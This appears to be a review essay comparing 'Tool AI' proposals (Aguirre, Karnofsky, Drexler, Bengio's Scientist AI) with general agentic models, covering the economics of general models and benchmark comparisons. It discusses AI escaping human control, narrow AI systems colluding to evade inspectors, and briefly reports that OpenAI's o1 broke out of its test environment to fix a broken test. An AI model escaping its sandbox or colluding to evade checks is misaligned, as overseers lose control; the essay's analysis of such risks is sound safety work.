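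Aguirre regards AI systems with only one of three properties, autonomy, generality or intelligence, as the least troublesome kind. An automatic bidder in an auction is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, is highly capable in one narrow field. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he wants them managed much more strictly. He compares tools to chainsaws and does not claim that they are safe in themselves.

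To enforce the limit, governments would cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for harm even if they had not been careless. Developers of more limited systems could earn protection from that liability. Officials could check compliance through the few companies that make the specialised chips, and they could apply the cap without first defining "general". But computing power is a rough substitute for the properties that worry Aguirre. A very large but harmless weather model might exceed the cap, and a more efficient training method might produce a dangerous system below it.

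On the essay's website, Keep The Future Human, Aguirre claims that tools could deliver "(almost) everything humanity wants". He argues that people have barely begun to exploit existing AI, and that some of the most capable systems, including those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are already fairly narrow. The world also has plenty of biologists and chemists, he says, who could achieve far more with better tools. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that humanity can build autonomous general systems later, once it knows how to do so safely, whereas it could not undo a catastrophe.

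This is a good argument for humanity as a whole, but a weaker one for someone dying of a disease that the delay leaves uncured. Aguirre says almost everyone would still enjoy the benefits after a wait, which is true only if the wait is short. Nobody knows how much sooner autonomous systems would find cures than scientists with good tools would, so it is uncertain how much people would lose by waiting.

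When a tool acts on its own, Aguirre wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, stated as a probability and backed by a reason to believe the number. He hopes that engineers will eventually supply mathematical proofs. They can already prove simple properties of short programs, and a property such as "an operator can always shut this program down" may be possible to define formally, unlike what counts as a handwritten seven. A developer might therefore be able to prove that people can stop a system long before anyone can prove that it does its job well. Aguirre calls the plan very ambitious, and no one has yet produced such a proof for a large learned model.

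### Agents with little knowledge and few powers

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, also name three properties, but a different set: intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goals that the AI pursues. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has all three, so removing any one should prevent most of the danger. For example, a chess program plays better than any person and has a goal in their sense, since it prefers winning to losing. It can do no harm because it can only move pieces.

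Their main proposal, Scientist AI, would develop explanations of the world and answer questions with probabilities. It would have no goals, and its only action would be to give its estimate. They restrict both goals and actions in case one restriction fails. But, like Karnofsky, they would let the system answer questions on any subject.

Bengio and colleagues discuss narrow agents more briefly. A developer could train an agent on limited data for one task, or distil it from a general model, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what the larger one does. The developer could then permit only the actions that belong to the task, such as driving a car or operating a robot in a drug laboratory. Limiting how far ahead the agent can plan would make it less able to form elaborate schemes. A Scientist AI could also examine each action the agent proposes and block those that seem too likely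 to cause harm. They claim only that these measures might make the risk small enough to accept.

Limiting what an AI agent learns can protect against mistakes in its permissions. An engineer might mistakenly leave a driving agent connected to a company's internal network. If the agent has learned only about roads, it probably won't be able to use the connection. A general model with the same permissions might have learned a great deal about breaking into computers.

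The four proposals lead to different judgements about two familiar kinds of product:

| Proposal | What it limits | A chatbot that only answers questions | A self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Acting without a person's decision | A tool, however much it knows | An agent |
| Drexler | The task each system performs | One model that provides many services | One service |
| Aguirre | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Allowed while people make the decisions | Allowed, because it is narrow |
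| Bengio and colleagues | Intelligence, goals or the power to act | May have acquired goals from training on human feedback | Possibly acceptable, if its knowledge and actions stay narrow |

Writers who cite "Tool AI" in favour of specialised models need to say which version they mean. Karnofsky's version would allow an adviser with unlimited knowledge, and Aguirre's would allow a general system that is not too autonomous or too capable.

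### How tools become agents

An AI system remains only an adviser as long as a person decides whether to follow each recommendation, and people find that tedious. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post described writing programs for ordinary office computing that first only answer a question. Once a program answers reliably, the administrator lets it act with as little human input as possible. Learning to do this without causing damage took long experience and many errors, and the programs still produced surprises.

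The essayist Gwern Branwen expects competition to have the same effect. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that AI systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards (reinforcement learning) will be more intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than systems confined to calculation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, argues that companies make agents because their users want them. It also warns that developers may create agents unintentionally, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it take more initiative. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

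A tool might even recommend that it be made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical case in which someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool, which may be faster and cleverer than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design, Scientist AI, has this weakness. A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have another program carry out each answer. The researchers suggest using a second copy of the system to withhold dangerous answers, but add that no technical measure will be enough without laws and international agreements.

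The forecasts about demand were right. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues report, the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general agents. The evidence on Gwern's claim about intelligence is mixed. Language models gained much of their breadth by predicting existing text, without acting on anything, although developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve them. This does little to help the case for tools, because once a capable model exists, the software that lets it act costs little to build compared with the model.

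Karnofsky had anticipated part of this objection, because some people had told him that teams racing for power would choose agents over tools. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the Singularity Institute's theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security that stopped people from launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to the Institute, but it implies that advisory software stays advisory only if somebody prevents people from changing it.

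A narrow model can do less than a general one if a user removes the human check. A route planner connected to a steering system can only follow routes, while a general model connected to a computer becomes an agent that can attempt almost anything a person does at a keyboard. To give the route planner comparable breadth, the user would have to train it on new data or replace it, which takes more money and skill than deleting a request for approval. This favours limiting what a system knows over limiting what it may do, at least where developers fear that users will remove their safeguards. It does not help if users switch to a general product.

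### Narrow parts in a general whole

Users can also get broad capabilities by connecting narrow systems. Suppose one program finds flaws in software, another writes code, another composes persuasive emails, and another decides which of them to run next. Each may pass every test of its single job, yet together they could break into a company's computers. Relins and Birks's rule for chains would not cover this one, because no step uses a general model.

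Testing every combination of services soon becomes impractical as their number grows. Twenty services can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. A developer can rule out most of these combinations by controlling which services may communicate, but those controls don't bind an outside user who buys services from different companies.

Aguirre still recommends composite systems, built from ordinary software and AI components that are not close to AGI, with people monitoring how the parts work together. One advantage is that people can read the messages passing between components more easily than they can interpret the numbers inside a single large model. But Aguirre says the composite would be both highly general and highly capable, so by his definition only its lack of autonomy keeps it from being forbidden. An owner could therefore create a forbidden system by letting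 the composite act without approval, even if its parts stayed the same. A regulator would have to inspect the whole system, and inspect it again after every change.

Narrow AI systems could also collude, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent this among systems that answer questions. In his view, collusion is fragile when the systems differ in knowledge and role, and when some compete to propose solutions while others look for faults and keep no memory of earlier rounds. A system rewarded for finding errors gains little by protecting a proposer it will never deal with again.

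Drexler's safeguard depends on variety, however, and adapting one model to many jobs reduces it. If the proposer and the inspector are built from the same model, they may have the same blind spots and miss the same fault without colluding. Drexler responded in 2023 that developers can make copies differ through further training and prompting. Experiments would have to show whether such copies differ enough, and a buyer who wants an independent check would be safer with two models from separate developers.

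### Control by whom

Keeping a tool under human control does not prevent the person controlling it from misusing it. Bengio and colleagues note that a user could ask a Scientist AI to help design a biological weapon or write election propaganda. Aguirre makes a similar point about chemical weapons. Someone who wants one now has to find and pay a team of chemists willing to break the law, but a capable, obedient tool would supply the expertise without moral objections.

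Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful tools, because people who can modify a model can usually remove its safety measures. But the same restrictions leave the tools with a few companies and governments, and he considers that concentration of power one of the main dangers of AI. He suggests public and non-profit developers, and assistants legally required to put their users' interests first. These proposals concern who owns AI and whom it must serve, and a government could apply them to a general chatbot as easily as to a specialised model.

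## Economic theory: why developers build general models, and when that goes wrong

Companies build general models mainly because they can spread one very large expense over many products. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost into three parts. The developer pays once for pre-training, the long first stage that produces the general model. The second part is fine-tuning the model for each area of use, which takes much less time, data and computing power. The third is running the model, which costs very little per request. In November 2024, OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens, or fragments of words, from GPT-4o.

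This pattern creates economies of scale, since the average cost falls as the developer sells more. It also creates economies of scope, since one model can edit text, plan holidays and check code for errors.

### How many uses pay for a general model

Let *F* be the cost of training a general model, *a* the cost of adapting it to one use, and *s* the cost of building a specialised tool for that use. For *n* uses, the general model is cheaper when *F* + *an* is less than *sn*, which happens once *n* is greater than *F* / (*s* − *a*).

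Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the research group Epoch that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million. If, for illustration, each adaptation cost $20,000 and each specialised tool cost $2 million, the general model would be cheaper from the 66th use onwards. With 10,000 uses, its average cost would fall to $33,000 per use.

Estimates of this kind usually cover only the final training run, not earlier trials or salaries. But doubling *F* only raises the threshold to 132 uses. The price of the specialised tool matters far more. If a team can build one for $50,000, because the job is simple and the data already exist, the general model needs more than 4,300 uses to be cheaper.

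A specialised model may also cost less to run. If it saves one cent per request, it recovers the extra $1.98 million after 198 million requests. A postal service that reads millions of envelopes a day would recover the money within months, but a small charity never would. El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount a similar observation by Adam Smith about workers. He described a pin factory that produced far more by dividing its work into eighteen operations, but noted that the size of the market limits how finely a firm can divide labour.

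El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage to defend specialisation. Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain if each concentrates on what it does relatively best, even if one of them is better at everything. The theory depends on the more productive country having limited labour, so that making more cloth means making less wine. It applies less well to software, because a company can run another copy of a general model whenever it has the computing power. But if computing power is scarce, the company has a reason to give simple jobs to smaller models.

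### A statistical reason to pool data

Developers also expect broad training to improve a model's accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that the gains from training on many kinds of data may be an example of Stein's paradox, which concerns estimating several unrelated quantities at once.

Suppose an analyst takes one noisy measurement of each of ten quantities, and each measurement has a variance of 1. If the analyst uses each measurement as the estimate of its quantity, the expected squared error is 1 per quantity and 10 in total, whatever the true values are.

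The James-Stein method multiplies all ten measurements by 1 − 8/*S*, where *S* is the sum of their squares and 8 is the number of quantities minus two. This usually moves every estimate towards zero. The expected total error becomes 10 minus 64 times the average value of 1/*S*. If all ten true values are zero, that average is 1/8, so the expected total error falls from 10 to 2.

The improvement is smaller when the true values are far from zero, but the total error is always below 10. If nine of the true values are zero and the tenth is 5, the total error is about 8. But the error on the tenth quantity rises from 1 to about 2.7, because the method pulls its measurement of around 5 towards zero along with the rest. A buyer who needs only the tenth quantity would do better with the plain measurement.

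A hospital that treats a rare disease could be in that buyer's position. A general model might have a lower average error across medicine but handle this disease worse than a model trained on it alone. Fine-tuning might correct the problem, but the hospital would have to test the model to find out.

The paradox refutes the assumption that data about one subject can never help with another. The benefit is easier to understand when the subjects are related. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, which predict what a person will like partly from the choices of people with similar tastes. The paradox does not prove that general AI models are more accurate, because neural networks do not shrink their answers by one common factor, and their developers do not minimise squared error over a fixed list of quantities.

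### Uses that nobody planned

A developer may lose a lot by funding only the tasks it can name in advance. In an invented example, AI has 1,000 possible uses, each with a 1% chance of being worth $1 million and otherwise worth nothing. Each use is worth $10,000 on average, so nobody would spend $2 million on a specialised tool for one of them. With a general model, an employee might try each idea for $500. All 1,000 trials would cost $500,000 and find about ten successes, worth about $10 million in total.

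People have experimented on this scale. Korinek and Vipra report that users created more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI allowing it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) cites an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of over 150,000 published adaptations of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Many of these attempts may have been useless.

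Cheap experiments are also biased toward uses that benefit whoever runs them, and these often benefit other people too, but not always. People drop an idea when it loses them money, but they have less reason to drop one that loses money for somebody else. A company might try a hundred uses and keep the five that raise its profits, and one of those five might do so by making it harder for customers to claim refunds.

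Economists have studied the same issues in older inventions such as the steam engine and the electric motor. *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), by Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, describes inventions that many industries use, that keep improving, and that make further invention in those industries more productive. When factory owners redesign their buildings around electric motors, they increase demand for better motors, and better motors make it worthwhile to redesign more factories.

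The paper's main conclusion supports the case for building general models. The motor maker pays to improve its motors but receives only part of the benefit, since the factories keep the rest. The factory owners likewise receive only part of the benefit from their redesigns. Each side therefore invests less than would be best for both together, and improvements come too late. If general AI models work the same way, a government that discouraged their development would worsen an existing shortage of investment.

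The benefits of a general-purpose technology may take a long time to arrive. *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, by Helpman and Trajtenberg, models an economy in which each new technology needs compatible equipment and skills before it is useful. Output grows slowly or falls while firms develop these, then grows strongly. In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect similar delays for AI in industries such as agriculture and construction. They think the obstacles may lie less in the technology than in the incentives and adjustment costs that organisations face.

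Much of that slower work has a specific purpose. A hospital that wants a general model to summarise its records has to make the records readable by software, decide who checks the summaries, and train its staff. The theory therefore supports general models, but it also implies that most of the gains depend on people defining particular tasks and reorganising work around them.

The theory is hard to test in the early years, because growth would be slow at first whether the technology later produced a boom or disappointed. Forecasts differ widely. Korinek and Vipra cite projections from banks and consultancies that generative AI, which produces text and images, may underpin 7% to 10% of the world economy within a decade. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that it would add only 0.07% a year to growth.

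### Which fields adapt a general model

Even a very cheap general model will not reach every field. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) presents a mathematical model of the deal between a generalist, which develops a general model, and a specialist, which adapts it for one field.

The two companies first agree how to divide future revenue. The generalist then decides how much to spend on the general model's performance, and the specialist decides how much to spend on improving it further for its own customers. In the simplest version, revenue equals final performance. If the generalist brings performance to 21 and the specialist raises it to 25, revenue is 25. With an agreed share of 80%, the generalist receives 20 and the specialist 5, and each pays its own costs out of that.

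A generalist that could set the revenue split might still choose to share with the specialist. Suppose that each company's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes, and that any given improvement costs the specialist half as much as it costs the generalist. Laufer and colleagues' formulas then imply that the generalist earns most by keeping two thirds of the revenue. Its profit is a third higher than if it kept all the revenue, because sharing gives the specialist a reason to improve the product.

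Laufer and colleagues then ask what specialists in many different fields would do once the general model is available. The answer depends mostly on two comparisons that each specialist can make before spending anything on improvements:

- whether its share of the revenue from selling the model unchanged would cover the fixed cost of entering the field
- whether a small improvement would add more to its share of revenue than to its costs

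A specialist that can cover its entry cost and would gain from small improvements becomes a contributor and improves the model before selling it. If it can only cover its entry cost, it becomes a free-rider and sells the model as it is. If neither condition holds, it abstains. A specialist that would gain from small improvements but can't cover its entry cost at first has to work out whether any larger investment would eventually make a profit.

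A travel company might free-ride, since a general chatbot can already suggest an itinerary. A medical software company might contribute, particularly if it has suitable data. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, point out that a healthcare provider already holds treatment records that OpenAI would have to buy. A company considering a tool for a rare disease might abstain, because regulatory approval is expensive and there are few patients.

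Companies base these decisions on revenue, which can be a poor measure of need. The patients with the rare disease might benefit more than the tourists, but a company cannot earn much from so few of them. A free-rider may also leave a product worse than its users would want if they understood its faults. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a full analysis would have to include consumers and other people the technology affects.

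In the standard version of their model, the specialist also earns nothing if the two companies fail to agree. This leaves out the possibility of building a specialised model instead. If the medical software company could earn $1 million from its own tool, it would reject any deal worth less than that. A workable specialised alternative can therefore improve the terms a field gets from the developer of a general model, even if nobody builds it.

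*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) adds the generalist's decision about how much of its model to release. A more open model is cheaper for the specialist to modify, but the specialist must pay more of the cost of running it. If that cost is greater than its share of the revenue, the specialist chooses not to modify the model. In this analysis, generalists tend to prefer keeping their models closed as performance improves, because a strong model can earn plenty from subscriptions without a specialist's improvements.

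A developer may also set a low initial price to keep the customer. Xu and colleagues analyse a company that learns to adapt one developer's AI model more cheaply as it gains experience with it. That experience makes a rival's model less attractive by comparison, so the developer may charge little at first and earn its profit later. A team comparing a general model with a specialised tool should therefore include the cost of leaving the general model in a few years.

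Xu and colleagues also find that policies to help these customers can backfire. If a government forces the developer to be fully open, the developer may raise its initial fee because it expects to lose the customer to a rival. A subsidy for using the model can lead the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy. Both results hold only under certain conditions, and the harm from forced openness can disappear when experience with one model is useful for another. These are mathematical predictions of what could happen, and they don't measure how often it does.

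### Cheap uses that harm other people

The models in the previous section leave out harm to people outside the deal. For example, a specialised tool might cost $2 million to build, while adapting an existing general model costs $20,000. Two organisations each have a planned use that would be worth $100,000 to them. One use would do $10,000 of harm to outsiders, and the other would do $150,000.

Each organisation would gain $80,000 by adapting the general model, so both go ahead. Once the harm to outsiders is included, society gains $70,000 from the less harmful use and loses $70,000 from the more harmful one. The overall effect is zero because the organisations' combined gain of $160,000 equals the outsiders' loss.

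A rule that allowed only specialised tools would prevent both uses, since neither organisation would pay $2 million for something worth $100,000. The overall effect would again be zero. Thirty organisations that wanted the same tool could still gain by sharing its cost, so the rule would mainly eliminate uses with few buyers, whether harmful or not.

A review before deployment can do better than either policy if it is cheap enough. The table assumes that the organisation pays for the review, that the reviewers make no mistakes, and that nobody applies for a use they expect the reviewers to refuse.

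| Policy | Use with $10,000 of harm | Use with $150,000 of harm | Net effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap adaptation, no review | +$70,000 | −$70,000 | $0 |
| Specialised tools only | Nobody builds it | Nobody builds it | $0 |
| Review costing $30,000 | +$40,000 | Review stops it | +$40,000 |
| Review costing $90,000 | Organisation gives up | Review stops it | $0 |
| Organisations pay for the harm they do | +$70,000 | Organisation gives up | +$70,000 |

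At $90,000, the review would turn the organisation's $80,000 gain into a $10,000 loss, so it abandons a use that would have done some good. The organisation would accept any price below $80,000, but society gains only if the review costs less than $70,000. At $75,000, the use would go ahead even though its total costs exceeded its benefits.

The right policy also depends on how common harmful uses are. Without review, society gains overall if more than half of uses are of the less harmful kind. Reviewing everything for $30,000 is better than reviewing nothing only if that share is below 70%. Above 70%, reviewing so many acceptable uses costs more than the harm the reviews prevent. A regulator could avoid much of this cost by using a short questionnaire to select only the riskier uses for a full review.

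Making organisations pay for the harm they do gives the best result in the table, because they know what their use is worth and would stop if the harm exceeded that value. It works only if the victims can show who harmed them and the organisation can afford to pay. A patient who receives the wrong drug might be able to prove who was responsible, but an office worker who loses ten minutes a day to needlessly long emails will not sue over it.

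The example cannot show whether real uses resemble the $10,000 case or the $150,000 case. But low costs alone do not justify capability-first deployment, because the same $20,000 adaptation makes both uses possible. Banning general models is also a crude remedy when someone can tell the two uses apart for less than $70,000.

### Will a few companies control the market?

High fixed costs often lead to monopoly. In September 2023, Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. They wrote that a single producer would be most efficient in principle, because companies that train similar models each pay for the same work, but that in practice it could use its power to overcharge.

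The market instead became more competitive over the following year. By November 2024, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals. Competition had pushed prices down almost to the cost of running the models. Large economies of scale did not protect the leader from rivals who could raise enough money. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

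Korinek and Vipra still think concentration could return. Many online platforms also began with years of fierce competition and heavy losses, before most companies failed and the survivors earned monopoly profits. AI models are less prone to this in some respects, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join, whereas a social network is useless without other members. But spending on computing power for the leading models had roughly tripled every year, and at some point few companies may be able to afford it. The market may grow fast enough to support that spending, but Korinek and Vipra say it is unclear which will grow faster.

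Azoulay and colleagues expect a few companies to dominate for a different reason. They think rivals will be able to copy the technology but will struggle to obtain the computing facilities, large collections of private data and other resources needed to use it well. Established companies could then confine newcomers to building applications on top of their models, as Apple and Google do with smartphone apps. Schrepel and Pentland (2025), in *Competition between AI foundation models*, describe the existing competition as strong but warn that a handful of companies could end up controlling the market.

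Companies also have a reason to own both the general model and the products they build on it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite economic research finding that firms prefer to own a supplier when it is hard to specify what the supplier must deliver. That is often true of AI. A hospital can specify the size of a syringe in a contract, but it would have trouble specifying a good discharge summary. This difficulty can encourage the same company to supply the model and decide what people use it for.

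Concentration might make AI safer in one respect. Vipra and Korinek point out that competition can push companies to release products quickly and spend less on safety research, and a company without close rivals can take more time. But if many organisations rely on the same model, they are all exposed to its faults, and a company without rivals is under less pressure to fix them.

### What restraint achieves when rivals carry on

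The $150,000 use from the earlier example illustrates the argument that rivals will supply whatever one developer withholds. If one developer refuses to supply it and there is a 90% chance that a rival will supply it instead, the refusal prevents an average of $15,000 of harm, but the developer loses the whole sale.

This is a serious objection to relying on voluntary restraint, and the rapid spread of models better than GPT-4 suggests that rivals can often provide a substitute. It is a weaker defence of the use itself, which does the same harm whoever supplies it. The 90% figure also depends on how good the substitute is. A developer whose model is a year ahead of the others can delay some uses by a year if it refuses to supply them.

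Sometimes the companies themselves would prefer that everyone held back. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test their products thoroughly or cut the tests short to sell sooner. If both test thoroughly, each earns $8 million a year. If both cut the tests short, accidents and lawsuits reduce their earnings to $5 million each. If only one cuts them short, it earns $12 million by taking customers from the other, which earns $1 million.

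Each developer earns more by cutting the tests short, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Vipra and Korinek warn of something similar when they describe races in which companies rapidly release unsafe models.

Coordination can change the result if the developers expect to compete for a long time. Suppose each promises to test thoroughly for as long as the other does, and to stop for good if the other cheats. Cheating brings an extra $4 million in the first year and costs $3 million in every year after that. Keeping the promise pays if the competition has at least a 57% chance of continuing for another year on the same terms. The minimum rises to 76% if cheating takes two years to discover. Inspections that reveal cheating sooner therefore make an agreement easier to sustain.

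A company that expects to win permanently has less reason to keep such a promise. Korinek and Vipra describe how a company could win this way in AI, where a developer can use its best model to help write the next one. If that advantage grows with each generation, a small lead could become a lasting one, and the threat of future retaliation would do little to deter the leader. Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to check. Vipra and Korinek report that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google stopped publishing its AI research freely and began holding it back until it had turned the research into products.

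Companies have even less reason to restrain one another when outsiders bear all the harm. If the accidents in the example hurt only strangers who could not sue, both developers might earn more by cutting the tests short, and neither would want an agreement. Only a law or public pressure would then change their behaviour. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to withhold a product, in which case a government would have to permit the agreement or impose the rule itself.

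Countries face a similar problem, but the answer depends on where the harm occurs. If a government bans an unreliable system for marking school exams, it protects its own pupils even if every other country keeps using the system. But if it stops its companies from developing models that can break into computers, its hospitals remain exposed to attackers who use foreign models, and it may lose tools for defending the hospitals.

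The race argument is therefore much stronger for developing general capabilities than for permitting particular uses. A country can train the most capable models and still forbid their use in deciding who gets a loan. It would lose some profit and convenience, but very little of the knowledge or computing power that matters in competing with other countries.

### Innovation in the wrong direction

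Bresnahan and Trajtenberg were concerned that markets produce too little innovation, and Acemoglu argues that markets can also produce the wrong kind. His *Distorted Innovation* (2023) sets out a model in which companies choose between technologies according to the profit they expect. They may not choose what is best for society if one technology allows a higher mark-up, or if it does more harm or good to outsiders. His rough estimates suggest that these distortions are large in industrial automation, health care and energy.

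For example, a developer with money for one project might have to choose between software that replaces call-centre staff and software that helps nurses notice when a patient is getting worse. Suppose the call-centre software would earn the developer $15 million and be worth $16 million to society. The nursing software would be worth $40 million to society but would earn only $12 million, because most of the benefit would go to patients who don't pay the developer. The developer chooses the call-centre software, and society misses out on $24 million.

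The choice can affect later projects too, because the developer's engineers learn about call centres, its sales staff meet the managers who run them, and the next call-centre product becomes cheaper to make. The self-reinforcing expectations that Acemoglu described in work reported by ETV Bharat can have the same effect. A single company that switched to tools for nurses might find that hospitals had neither the budget nor the procedures to use them.

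A general model weakens this argument in one way, because its developer can sell it to both the call centre and the hospital. But the developer still has to decide which abilities to improve. If call centres bring in more revenue, the developer will spend more on polite conversation than on interpreting a patient's blood pressure. The hospital can fine-tune the model itself if it has the money and staff.

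Acemoglu's argument is difficult to test because doing so requires estimating the value of tools that nobody built. Governments may also choose badly, because officials know less than companies do about what is technically possible, and an industry that wants subsidies can usually cite some public benefit.

A government can reduce this risk by paying for a result instead of choosing a technology. In the nursing example, a health service could offer $10 million for software that reduced by an agreed amount the number of patients whose decline goes unnoticed. The nursing software would then earn the developer $22 million, more than the call-centre software. The health service would have to define the result and decide how to measure it in advance, as purpose-first advocates recommend, but the developer could use whichever kind of model worked.

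## Head-to-head tests of specialised and general models

If a health service pays for a result and lets developers choose the technology, it will find out whether a specialised or a general model delivers that result. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, the computer scientists Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues predict that the specialised model will. They argue that a system devoted to one task usually gains more from limited computing power than one that must also cover unrelated tasks. In their example, an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably be worse at folding proteins than one that does nothing else.

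The prediction assumes that both developers have the same resources. They rarely do, because a company that sells a general model to millions of people can spend far more on it than a small firm can on a medical tool. Most published tests compare products as their makers sell them. These tests can help a buyer choose, but they are weak evidence about whether specialisation itself helps.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

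Goldfeder and colleagues rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. For example, a forecaster has recorded whether there was frost on each of nine mornings and must predict the tenth. There are 1,024 possible ten-day records. Any nine-day record can continue with frost or without, so the rule "same as yesterday" is right in exactly 512 of the ten-day records, and so is the rule "opposite of yesterday". Averaged over all possible records, no rule predicts the tenth morning better than a coin toss.

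Frost comes in cold spells, so "same as yesterday" would do better in an actual winter, because it correctly assumes that cold weather tends to last. Goldfeder and colleagues are right to conclude that a learning method performs well only when its assumptions fit the problem. But the same assumption about cold weather also helps someone predict icy roads and demand for heating. The theorem doesn't establish how many useful tasks share the same assumptions. Summaries, translations and legal letters share a lot, including grammar and many facts about the world.

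Their other argument is that if a developer divides a fixed budget among more and more tasks, each task's share falls towards zero. But training for one task often helps with another, so the shrinking share does not settle the matter. Training for one task can also worsen performance on another, which researchers call negative transfer. This happens when the two tasks require conflicting changes to the model's internal numbers. A developer can check for it by training the same model with and without the extra task.

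Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each input, and Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation inside the model. This makes their thesis hard to refute, because even if a general chatbot beat every specialised product, they could still describe the chatbot as a collection of specialists, though that would not help the firms selling those products.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer an objection known as the bitter lesson, after a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed that methods using more computing power tend to overtake methods that build in human knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues agree and expect developers to need less and less knowledge of proteins, but they think a protein model will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

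### Programming contests

OpenAI's entry for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, relied heavily on a strategy designed by engineers. The system, o1-ioi, generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem and selected which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that it scored 213 points with 50 submissions. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

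OpenAI's later general model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems with 50 submissions. It had no strategy designed for the contest and chose its submissions from 1,000 candidate solutions per problem. During training, it had learned to do part of what engineers had programmed into o1-ioi.

This result is good evidence for the bitter lesson, but o3 was also a newer model, so the comparison mixes the effect of specialisation with that of a few months' progress in training. A cleaner test would have been to give o3 a hand-designed strategy as well and measure the difference.

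NVIDIA researchers did something similar with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates many programs, groups those that behave alike and ranks them. It then submits programs in rotation, because the contest limits attempts. With this help, gpt-oss-120b became the first downloadable model to reach gold-medal level on the 2025 problems. Contest-specific engineering was still useful, even though o3 had managed without it on the previous year's problems.

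Developers have also continued to specialise the models themselves. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a model that its developers fine-tuned on selected programming problems and worked examples, then trained further by rewarding programs that ran correctly. Both stages improved its score with a single attempt. With an added procedure for repeatedly correcting its programs, the model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems with 50 submissions. The developers later built a version for the 2026 contest alone.

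The contests therefore support both parts of Goldfeder and colleagues' reply to Sutton. OpenAI's hand-designed strategy soon stopped being useful, but extra training on one kind of problem continued to help.

### Medical questions

Researchers have compared the two kinds of system more directly in medicine, with conflicting results. Early tests favoured specialised models. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) tested small models, with 345 million parameters, that had been trained on hospital notes. After fine-tuning, even with few labelled cases, they substantially outperformed larger general models that received only instructions and examples in a prompt. A model trained on hospital notes may reveal patients' details, so the paper advises against releasing one to the public until someone has measured how much it leaks.

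A year later, *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) compared off-the-shelf general models with two specialised services. OpenEvidence searches the medical literature before it answers, and ChatRWD runs new comparative studies on request. The general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2% and 10% of the questions, OpenEvidence to 24% and ChatRWD to 58%. ChatRWD did particularly well on questions that no published study had addressed. The reviewers could tell the systems apart by the format of their answers, which may have influenced their ratings, but format alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

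By late 2025 the general models were ahead. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested OpenEvidence and another clinical reference tool, UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. They used 500 questions from MedQA, which is modelled on the American medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, which scores free-text answers against doctors' criteria. On MedQA, GPT-5 scored 96.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 91.4%, while OpenEvidence scored 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%. The gap between Claude and the clinical tools was small enough that it could be due to chance.

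The differences on HealthBench were much larger. GPT-5 scored 97.0%, and the clinical tools scored 74.3% and 75.2%. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers.

MedQA has been public since 2021, so the general models may have seen its questions during training. If GPT-5 were no better than OpenEvidence at questions new to both, and OpenEvidence had memorised none of the answers, GPT-5 would have had to memorise about 63% of them to score 96.2%. That is a large share, but possible for a test that has been online for four years. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that the clinical tools may have benefited from it too.

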